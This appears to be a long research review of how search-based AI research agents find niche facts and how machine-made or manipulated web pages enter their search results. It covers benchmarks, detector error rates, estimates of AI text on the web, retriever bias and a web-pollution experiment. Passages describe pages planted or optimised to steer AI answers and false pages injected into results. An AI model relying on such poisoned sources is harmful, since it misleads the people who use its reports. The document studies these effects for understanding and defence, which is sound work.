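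On the live web, researchers can't easily tell whether a failure comes from the search engine or the agent, because the results change and the engine's workings are hidden. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) solved this by using a fixed collection of 100,195 web pages for 830 BrowseComp questions. On average, each question has about six pages of evidence and 76 that look relevant but don't help. OpenAI's o3 proposed the evidence pages, and student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking them. Any retriever can search the collection, so the researchers could change the retriever and keep everything else the same.

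| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with an embedding retriever | Evidence found with the embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 36.9% |

The better retriever more than doubled the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Given all the evidence pages, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. The formula's $u$ was therefore already above 0.9 under ideal conditions, and most of the errors came from a low $p$. The models are from 2025, but *CORE* (2026) still uses the benchmark, alongside newer versions that search six million Wikipedia articles or a far larger sample of the web.

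Embedding search beats BM25 on BrowseComp, although BM25 wins on the rarest PopQA questions. This is probably because PopQA questions name their subject, while BrowseComp questions describe it through clues, which leaves BM25 no rare name to match. For example, a BrowseComp-style question might ask about "a small-town library that a flood forced to move in the 1930s" instead of "the Alder Fork library".

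The benchmark also makes finding the page easier than it is in practice. Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions because they couldn't load at least one of the pages o3 cited, and some of those links were invented. Every remaining question has evidence that a strong agent or a patient student could find. The collection is also small. When the researchers added 9.7 million other web pages, the embedding retriever's top five results contained 11.6% of the evidence, down from 14.5%.

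### Following the page or the memory

Once a search returns the right page, the model still has to use it. Taghavi and colleagues summarise research from 2024 in which models readily accepted coherent outside text that contradicted their memory, but tended to rely on their memory when the evidence was mixed.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied 225 facts that had changed since the models they tested were trained, such as a footballer's club or a drug's label. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered that Chriss was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

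With its normal web search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups the same fixed search results. Answers written from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the old fact 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, but never when the researchers put the page in its prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still endorsed the old fact in 8 of 49 cases when given the page. The new club often ranked above the old one partway through Qwen3-8B's computation, but the old one ranked higher near the end.

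These errors occur only when a model's old memory conflicts with the page, and a model rarely has such a memory on a niche topic. It will probably follow the page more readily there, even if the page is false.

Conflicts between pages cause more trouble. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, collected questions whose answers change quickly. GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with its built-in search, but it did much worse with outside search tools than with the built-in one. To trace the errors, the researchers reran the model with only the right pages, and then with those pages plus everything else the search had returned. If the first run succeeded and the second failed, the other pages had misled the model. Misleading pages were the main cause of failure for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

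That seems to contradict BrowseComp-Plus, where finding the evidence was the main problem, but its questions are different. A record that changes every year leaves many pages online with old or slightly different versions of the answer, while an obscure fact may appear on only one page. In 72% of the errors in Pengpun and colleagues' test, the search never returned the right subject. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right subject but rejected it. On niche topics, $p$ is usually the main limit.

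Specialist subjects can also lower $u$, because a reader needs background knowledge to use a page. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. A model could fail in the same way after finding the right medical page.

### What repeated search adds

A one-pass search has to guess the right words in advance, which is hardest on a niche topic. In BrowseComp-Plus, a single search with the full question returned 14.5% of the evidence pages in its top five results. GPT-5 found 79.0% of them over about 22 searches. If each search had an independent 14.5% chance of returning a given page, 22 searches would find about 97%:

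$$1 - (1 - 0.145)^{22} \approx 0.97$$

The comparison is rough because GPT-5 wrote its own queries, but it suggests that many later searches returned pages it had already found, or that some pages were hard to reach with any query it tried.

Repeated search helps most when each query uses something the agent has just read, such as the name of the Ladies' Reading Circle in the Alder Fork example. In Pengpun and colleagues' test, 56–58% of the reasoning model's follow-up searches added detail to the previous query, compared with 35–40% for the version without reasoning. By about the fifteenth search, the version without reasoning was repeating an earlier query word for word about a third of the time.

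*LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each search query and found that more than half of the agents' queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from a page. After a failed search, agents often just rephrased the query. When a search did return supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. The agents still answered most BrowseComp questions, so they must often have reached the answer some other way, which may not be possible on a niche topic.

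Agents also benefit from reading full pages, because the next clue may not appear in a search snippet or the first paragraph. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 read whole documents instead of only the first 512 tokens, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. An agent can also follow a page's references to a source that a search engine ranks poorly, or switch to another archive, such as a newspaper collection with its own search box.

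Searching in another language can also reach new pages, but the model has to understand the name. In one Japanese passage, the model mistook 米, a newspaper abbreviation for the United States, for a surname. It searched for "Mi surname" and never tried "United States". Failed searches accounted for 76.8% of errors in Hindi, Tamil and Japanese, and 62.5% in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet.

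### Facts that search can't reach

Search doesn't help if no page states the fact. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) sorted 1,200 errors by a system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia and Wikidata. In 26.0% of the errors, the system's collection had no entry for the subject. In 12.1%, the entry existed but the search missed it, and in 8.2%, the system found the entry but answered wrongly. Accuracy was 74.3% for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly page views and 41.2% for those with fewer than 100. The open web covers more than Wikipedia does, so a deep research agent would find information on some of the missing subjects.

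Other facts are on the web in a form the agent can't use. A newspaper archive behind a paywall may show only a snippet, and Walters and colleagues' results suggest that answers based on snippets are less reliable. A scanned page without searchable text won't match a query about its contents.

Some knowledge never reaches the web. Badhe and colleagues' examples of sparsely recorded knowledge include local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts, craft techniques in handwritten manuscripts, and the history of regions whose records were digitised late. Skills taught by demonstration may never be written down.

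The size of the mill owner's bequest could be in a probate file that nobody has scanned. If so, more searches won't find it, and a model asked for a figure may give a typical one, as it did with the Carnegie grant. The report should state that the agent found no figure and that the county courthouse may have the file.

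## What counts as contaminated web content, and how common it is

Search helps on a niche topic only if the pages it finds are right, since the model will probably follow a false one. Language models now write a large share of new web pages, but a page written by AI isn't necessarily bad. Most surveys measure how many pages are written by AI and can't detect which pages are bad.

Contaminated content is web text that makes retrieved evidence worse because it is false, empty, copied or built to steer AI answers. One way to test a page is to ask whether the agent would have better evidence for its report if the page were removed from the search results. If so, the page is contaminated.

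### Four kinds of contamination

Empty mass-produced articles exist mainly to attract visitors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) traces 18 sites, with more than 290,000 posts in total, to a single advertising account. Each site covers one keyword, such as eggs, and credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Such an article may contain nothing false, but it takes one of the ten places in a list of search results and fills the agent's context window with text that doesn't answer its question.

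Other pages repeat an error that began elsewhere, which can happen without anyone being dishonest or using AI. If only the genealogy blog dates Alder Fork's flood to 1938, an agent can weigh the blog against the newspaper column. If three travel sites copy the blog, four pages have the wrong date and one has the right date.

Companies also build pages for AI systems to quote, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, companies post rankings that promote their own products and pay Reddit users to write about those products. Such a ranking can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate, because the company chose what to compare.

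Planted falsehoods are claims that someone publishes knowing they are false. He and Govindan mention news sites that used machine-generated text to spread election disinformation. An agent can't see the publisher's motive, so a planted date looks the same to it as a mistaken one. But someone who plants a claim can choose a topic that few other pages cover and publish as many copies as they like.

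### Machine-made pages can be good evidence

A page is machine-made if a language model wrote most of its text, whether or not the text is true. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites published between 2022 and 2025. Their detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They found evidence that AI text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no statistically significant evidence that it makes the web less accurate. That result doesn't rule out a small effect, or a larger one on subjects that few people check.

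Some pages about the Alder Fork library show how the two properties come apart:

| Page | Machine-made? | Contaminated? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's accurate summary of the newsletter and the newspaper column, with links to both | Yes | Not by itself |
| A person's blog post that dates the flood to 1938 | No | Yes, it is false |
| A historian's article after a chatbot tidied the prose | No | No |
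| An accurate machine translation of the newspaper column | Yes | Not by itself |
| A long article on "the heritage of small-town libraries" with no facts about the town | Either | Yes, it is empty |

The accurate summary is the hardest of these to classify. It does no harm to an agent that reads it and follows its links. But if the agent also reads the newsletter and reports that two sources agree, it overstates the evidence, because both pages rest on the same original. Whether a page contaminates the evidence therefore depends partly on what else the agent has retrieved and how it counts sources.

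A machine translation raises the same problem, since its wording is machine-generated but its facts come from the newspaper. It can also lose details, such as by turning the Ladies' Reading Circle into "a women's book group", which would leave the agent without the name it needed for its next search.

The historian's article still counts as human because the historian did the research and wrote most of the text, but a detector may classify it differently. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before modern chatbots existed. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of the originals, but after a language model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), another commercial detector, Originality.ai,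 wrongly flagged 88% of human articles that the models Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished.

### Model collapse is a different problem

Search-time contamination, where leaked answers spoil a benchmark, is a separate problem from contaminated content. Model collapse is damage to a model from training on machine-made text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be after training on the same amount of naturally generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Shumailov and colleagues showed that indiscriminate training on model output makes rare events disappear from what a model learns. A model damaged in this way would probably recall niche topics even less well.

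How likely this is in practice is in dispute. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that a training set with as little as 0.1% machine-made text can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) replies that the outcome depends on whether new text replaces old text or accumulates beside it. Suppose developers start with one batch of human text and each generation of models adds an equal batch of its own. If each batch replaces the last, no human text remains after the first round. If the batches accumulate, the human share after $t$ rounds is

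$$\frac{1}{t+1}$$

The share of human text shrinks towards zero, but the text stays in the training set. The leading AI labs also already hold large collections of it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a proof that training stays stable if the proportion of real data remains high enough. Developers also deliberately train on machine-made text, so its presence alone isn't evidence of a problem.

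Model collapse changes a model's parameters, and therefore its closed-book answers. Contaminated content instead enters a run through the outputs of Search and Read, so a contaminated page can spoil a report the day the page goes online, even if the model was trained perfectly.

Graphite, a marketing agency that advises companies on visibility in AI search, has borrowed the phrase for what it calls "AI search collapse". In its simulations, models first used real web pages to answer questions such as which San Francisco restaurant is best. Graphite then turned the answers into articles and supplied those as sources in later rounds, and the models became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations. Despite the name, the problem comes from retrieving copied pages, not from training. Axios points out that Graphite has a commercial stake in the subject and that a simulation doesn't show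 that real AI search is collapsing.

### How detectors work and how often they err

Estimates of how much web text is machine-made depend on detectors, programs that judge whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the text is. The simplest method in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) averages the log-probability that a language model gives to each of the text's $n$ tokens:

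$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A high average probability suggests machine-made text, because language models tend to write what they find probable. Binoculars, a free detector, refines this test by comparing the predictions of two models. But famous human writing can also be predictable. He and Govindan's system, which uses Binoculars, classed a site that hosts the Bible as machine-made because the Bible often appears in training data.

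The AI-text detectors Pangram and GPTZero use neural networks trained on large collections of human and machine-made text. Pangram's training data pairs human samples with closely matching machine-made ones.

Both types make two kinds of error. Let $h$ be the share of machine-made pages that a detector catches and $e$ the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. If the true share of machine-made pages is $m$, the detector flags a share $F$:

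$$F = h\,m + e\,(1-m) \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{F-e}{h-e}$$

Wrongly flagging human pages as machine-made matters most where machine-made pages are rare. In an example from He and Govindan, 5% of sites are machine-made, and a detector flags all of them along with 1% of the human-made sites. About a sixth of the flagged sites are then human-made.

The measured error rates of AI-text detectors vary widely with the test material. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* tested Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and on average missed fewer than 2% of articles that Graphite generated with recent models. Those generated articles were an easy test because nobody had edited them.

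In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested AI-text detectors on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of low-quality AI text. Assuming all the articles were machine-made, Pangram missed 31% of them and GPTZero 30%.

Human-written web pages are also harder for AI detectors to classify than benchmark texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a free version of Pangram to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts as AI-generated. Among web pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them.

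Detectors also go out of date. He and Govindan's system missed about 2% of the sites they made in 2025 with the AI builder from Wix, a web-hosting company. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new sites, as well as every test site they wrote with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector classified all 1,320 pages correctly in a smaller test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Surveys that rely on free detectors therefore probably undercount recent machine-made text.

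Detectors disagree partly because they count different things as AI writing. Visokay and colleagues found that the free version of Pangram flagged 94.2% of texts that people had written together with a language model, while Binoculars flagged 34.1%. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of 1,000 newspaper articles. In 108 of the 118 disagreements, Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human. Results also depend on the threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false alarms on whole essays rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts.

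### How much of the web is machine-made

Graphite estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mostly AI-generated. It ran three detectors on 55,400 articles and list-style posts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and averaged the results. The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The estimate excludes shop pages, forums and home pages.

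Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, correcting for detector errors with a more elaborate version of the formula above. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A Pew Research Center survey, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), put the share of English pages at only 10% in July 2026.

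| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | Websites in the early-2026 part of their sample | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
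| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's launch | Over a third |

The gap between 10% and 32.8% is surprising, because both teams used Common Crawl and the free Pangram. Pew published the share that the detector flagged, without a correction. Correcting it with a 72% catch rate, which Visokay and colleagues measured on one benchmark, and a 1% false-alarm rate gives

$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.72-0.01}\approx 0.13$$

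so missed pages explain only a little of the gap if the detector performed equally well in both studies. It probably didn't. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests a stricter setting that would also miss more machine-made text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Pew's "over a third" has a narrower base, since Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages.

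The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found a plateau in the machine-made share of new articles, while Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-made share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since then. A steady share of new pages can still raise the share of all pages. If 20 of 100 existing pages are machine-made and people publish 20 more, half of them machine-made, the overall share rises from 20% to 25%. This explains why the share kept rising, but not why it rose faster after early 2025. Some of the growth may come from pages that aren't articles, or from people using AI to edit existing pages.

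A 2022 Europol report, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Neither study found a share close to that.

The share of pages containing AI text varies widely across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it is 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. They also ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. The share was 11.6% in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups consist of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and accounted for 78.8% of the increase since late 2021. A county historical society's website and most other pages about a town like Alder Fork are probably in these groups.

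### What reaches search results and AI answers

Exposure contamination is the share of machine-generated pages among search results, which are the only pages an agent reads. It includes accurate pages, so it measures how much machine-generated text the agent encounters, not how much harm that text does.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* analysed Google results for 31,493 search phrases in June 2025. About 14% of the articles on the first two pages were machine-made, as were 7% of those in first place. Among articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, the share was 18%. Graphite's detector for this study wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of machine-made ones, so the formula reduces 14% to about 10% and 18% to about 14%. These shares are far below the 50% figure for new articles, but Google's results also include articles from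 before ChatGPT, so the gap doesn't prove that Google filters out machine-made articles.

He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-made. At least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions, and in the top twenty for 63.5%. If five searches each had an independent 43.8% chance, the chance of meeting at least one machine-made site would be

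$$1-(1-0.438)^5\approx 0.94$$

An agent's searches on one topic overlap, so the real chance is lower, but a run of twenty searches will often meet such pages.

Several groups have audited which sources AI search tools cite. The audits below all tested ordinary AI search, not deep research modes.

For *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026), Trellner Research asked two Perplexity models on 2 September 2026 for the five best products in each of 380 software categories, such as museum collection management. Of the 7,534 citations in the answers, 59.8% went to sites outside the 100,000 most visited, and 23.4% went to sites outside the top million. Low traffic doesn't imply low quality, since few people visit a county historical society's site either.

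Three sites in the sample look more suspicious. None existed before December 2023, and they share a page template and a pair of name servers, so Trellner Research infers that they have one owner. Together they had published 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages. Two of their home pages are labelled "Facts & Grounding Page", and grounding is the industry's term for giving retrieved text to a model. For "project estimation software", two of the sites listed the same top three products in the same order. An agent that retrieved both could mistake this for agreement between independent reviewers.

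Yet the three sites received only 181 citations, 2.4% of the total, across 41 categories. The third most cited site overall was guideflow.com, the blog of a company that sells interactive product demos. It received 194 citations in 96 categories, and the company competes in none of them. Trellner Research found nothing deceptive about the blog. It is weak evidence about the products in those categories, but under the page-removal test, it counts as contaminated only if a better review would take its place.

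Trellner Research collected the audit's data through Perplexity's API and published the results on its own website. It didn't test Google or Perplexity's consumer app. It looked up each cited site's traffic and age but didn't run a detector on the cited pages, so 59.8% is not the share of machine-made sources. The audit used one prompt per category on one day. The two models each returned exactly 3,767 citations with almost the same distribution, which suggests they share a search system. The second model therefore adds little independent evidence.

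Within a day, a blog post about the audit introduced an error. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that the three-site network was the third-largest source for Perplexity's recommendations, but Guideflow was third. An agent that found only this post would repeat the error and cite a working link for it.

Allaham and Diakopoulos tested whether cited pages were AI-generated by putting 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the interfaces that people use. They extracted text from 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, and Pangram classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. If Pangram missed 31% of AI-generated pages here too, and made no mistakes on human ones, the overall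 share would be about 23%. Perplexity's 9.4% is about half of Graphite's 18%, probably in part because Graphite counted only articles, while this audit included other pages, such as government sites. The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) rated whole sites and found that those cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those in the ordinary first-page results, although nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear in those results at all. Kakimov and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *User First Intelligence* (2026), classified individual documents. For questions about health, money and similar topics, they found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for how highly each page ranked. The two findings are compatible because a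 credible site can publish AI-generated pages, and those pages can be accurate.

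## How machine-made pages rise in search results

A machine-made page can reach a report only if a ranker puts it among the first results. The rankers that researchers can test score how well a page matches the query, not whether it is true. A language model can easily write a page that stays on topic, reads smoothly and repeats the words people search for.

### Keyword rankers

BM25, the standard keyword ranker, gives a page $d$ a score for each word $w$ in the query $q$ and adds up the scores:

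$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\log\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f}{k_1(1-b+b\,\ell)+f}$$

$N$ is the number of pages in the collection and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word, so the first factor is large for a rare word such as "Alder". In the second factor, $f$ is the number of times the word appears on the page and $\ell$ is the page's length divided by the average length. $k_1$ and $b$ are often set to 1.2 and 0.75.

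Suppose the county newsletter is three times the average length and uses the word "library" twice. Its second factor is $4.4/5=0.88$. A machine-made article of average length that uses the word six times gets $13.2/7.2\approx1.83$, about twice as much, even if it contains no facts about the library.

Machine-made text doesn't always rank higher, though. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight collections and GPT-4 rewrite the queries, both without changing the meaning. With the human queries, BM25 ranked human text higher in all eight collections. With GPT-4's queries, this advantage shrank in every collection and slightly reversed in three. On a scale from −1 (machine text always higher) to 1 (human text always higher), it fell from 0.35 to 0.19 on web-search questions and from 0.37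 to 0.01 on forum questions.

The same paper gives a mathematical reason. For a simple keyword ranker called query likelihood, the average score has an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]\le\sum_w P_Q(w)\log P_Q(w)-\mathrm{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,P_D)$$

$P_Q$ and $P_D$ are the word frequencies in the queries and the pages, and $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far apart they are, with 0 meaning identical. Only the last term depends on the pages, so the limit is highest for pages whose vocabulary resembles the queries. A deep research agent writes its own queries, so a keyword ranker will probably protect it less from machine-made pages than it protects a human searcher.

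### Rankers that learn from examples

Research on whether embedding retrievers favor machine-written text began with *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). They had language models rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts, and Llama 2 rewrite 109,739 Wikipedia passages, using little more than the instruction "Please rewrite the following text". They then searched the originals and rewrites together. Embedding retrievers tended to rank the rewrites higher, even though the two versions had nearly the same meaning. Neural re-rankers, which reorder a short list from a first search, favored the rewrites even more strongly. Dai and colleagues called this source bias.

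Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but dispute that the bias is built into these retrievers. They scored how well each retriever ranked the human and machine versions, subtracted the machine score from the human score, and divided by the average of the two, so a negative number means the machine versions ranked higher. On the abstracts, the retriever ANCE scored 15.3 for the human versions and 24.7 for the machine versions, a gap of −47%.

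Xion and Nejdl then tested Contriever before and after training it on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with human-marked answer passages. Before this training, the gap was +19.9% on the abstracts and +17.7% on the Wikipedia passages, in favour of human text. Afterwards it was −25.5% and −22.6%, in favour of machine text. When they instead trained Contriever on the human-written Wikipedia passages, the gap there was +96.4%, but training on Llama 2's rewrites of those passages produced −49.7%. If developers train future retrievers on web text without checking its origin, the bias could reinforce itself.

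*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect of training by testing 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels ranked machine text higher than human text in every collection, although some gaps were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. In MS MARCO, the passages people marked as answers were more predictable to a language model than the rest and used slightly rarer words. Machine-made text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to recognise good answers may also learn to score machine-made text highly.

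Researchers disagree about how much predictability matters by itself. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, had Llama 2 rewrite texts with varying amounts of randomness. On average, ANCE gave the more predictable versions higher scores. But under a stricter statistical test, the effect was significant and in the expected direction in only 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own networks and found that the more predictable version of a passage scored higher only about half the time, as expected by chance. Predictability may accompany other traits of polished, answer-like prose that the retrievers respond to.

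Training can also make a useful page harder to find. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) argues that retrievers learn to score some pages low whatever the query, and cites research in which they preferred fluent, formal text and Wikipedia-style prose. A scanned newsletter written by volunteers is in neither style, so the best source on a niche topic may be at a disadvantage.

### The NAVER experiment

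*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested what happens to answers as machine-made pages accumulate. The three researchers, who work for the South Korean search company NAVER, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 new pages per question, each merging a random selection of the ten originals. They prompted the model to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation and to include distinctive keywords from the originals.

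The researchers added these pages one at a time. After each addition, a ranker chose the top ten, and GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them with citations. One ranker was BM25 and the other was GPT-5-nano itself. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the answer matched the one in MS MARCO. The researchers tracked three rates:

- **Pool contamination** is the share of machine-made pages among all the pages available for a question. After $r$ additions it is $r/(10+r)$, so 20 additions give 67%.
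- **Exposure contamination** is the share of machine-made pages in the top ten.
- **Citation contamination** is the share of machine-made pages among those the answer cites.

| Ranker | Merged pages added | Share of pool | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
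| BM25 | 20 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 5 | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| Language model | 10 | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| Language model | 20 | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

With 20 merged pages in the pool, BM25 put about eight of them in the top ten, along with about two of the ten originals. A merged page therefore had a 40% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with 19% for an original. BM25 usually ranks human-written text higher for human-written queries, but here the prompt gave the model the keywords that raise a page's BM25 score.

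Accuracy barely moved because the merged pages were more often correct than the originals (66.8% compared with 51.7%, as judged by GPT-5-mini). A page that draws on several others has more chances to include the right answer. If two pages each had an independent 52% chance of containing it, a page that combined them without losing anything would have a 77% chance. The actual gain was smaller, probably because pages about the same question tend to be right or wrong together and the model sometimes dropped or garbled the answer.

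If the rankers paid no attention to correctness, the top ten would have gone from about 52% correct pages to about 64%:

$$0.19\times51.7+0.81\times66.8\approx64$$

Answers didn't improve nearly as much. The merged pages contained little that wasn't in the originals, so merging mostly added correct pages to the search results for questions the model could already answer.

### Deliberately false pages

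A second test added pages designed to mislead. GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait articles without seeing the original pages, and a rewriting step then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. GPT-5-mini still judged 38.4% of these pages correct, presumably because the rewriting had often changed facts other than the answer to the question.

| Ranker | False pages added | Share of top ten | Share of citations | Correct answers |
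|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 5 | 14.0% | 0% | 67.9% |
| BM25 | 10 | 24.3% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| BM25 | 20 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Language model | 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 5 | 0.02% | 0% | 66.6% |
| Language model | 10 | 0.01% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Language model | 20 | 0.09% | 0% | 67.9% |

With BM25, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, although the model almost never cited a false page. The false pages may have influenced answers without a citation, or pushed useful pages out of the top ten. The drop may also be mostly noise. With the language-model ranker, almost no false pages got through, yet accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0%. For two independent samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points:

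$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.68\times0.32}{1000}}\approx0.021$$

The true figure is probably smaller because both runs used the same questions, but 2.6 points is weak evidence of harm.

The language-model ranker, GPT-5-nano, probably blocked the false pages because of their clickbait style or thin content, not because it checked facts. Nearly half of the original pages were also incorrect, so a ranker that sorted pages by correctness would have placed some of the more accurate "false" pages above them, but GPT-5-nano let almost none through. A better-written false page might get past it, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't simulate expert attackers.

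### Is a stable score reassuring?

In the merged-page test, accuracy stayed steady while most of the evidence became synthetic, so a search company that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice the change. Yu and colleagues call this result "deceptively healthy" and argue that a system in this state would be vulnerable to false pages later.

Users still got answers that were at least as good. The merged pages' high rankings were also justified, since those pages were correct more often. The experiment did not test the claim about later vulnerability, because the researchers added merged pages and false pages in separate runs. They also inferred the loss of diversity from the share of machine-made pages instead of measuring diversity directly.

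Both sides have a point. Accuracy on a question with a known answer doesn't depend much on diverse sources, but an agent researching a disputed subject needs pages that disagree, and text that merges several sources can hide their differences. A merged article might keep only one of the two founding dates for Alder Fork's library, and reading eight such articles wouldn't help an agent explain the other.

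The set-up also differs from niche research. MS MARCO questions come from people using the Bing search engine, and every question in the test started with ten real pages. If Alder Fork had only four, even a perfect ranker would have to fill six of the top ten places with machine-made or irrelevant pages. The experiment covered only answers written after one search, whereas a deep research agent searches many times, which gives it more chances both to come across a false page and to find the original source. Some of the "real" pages may have been machine-made too, since the researchers took whatever Google returned.

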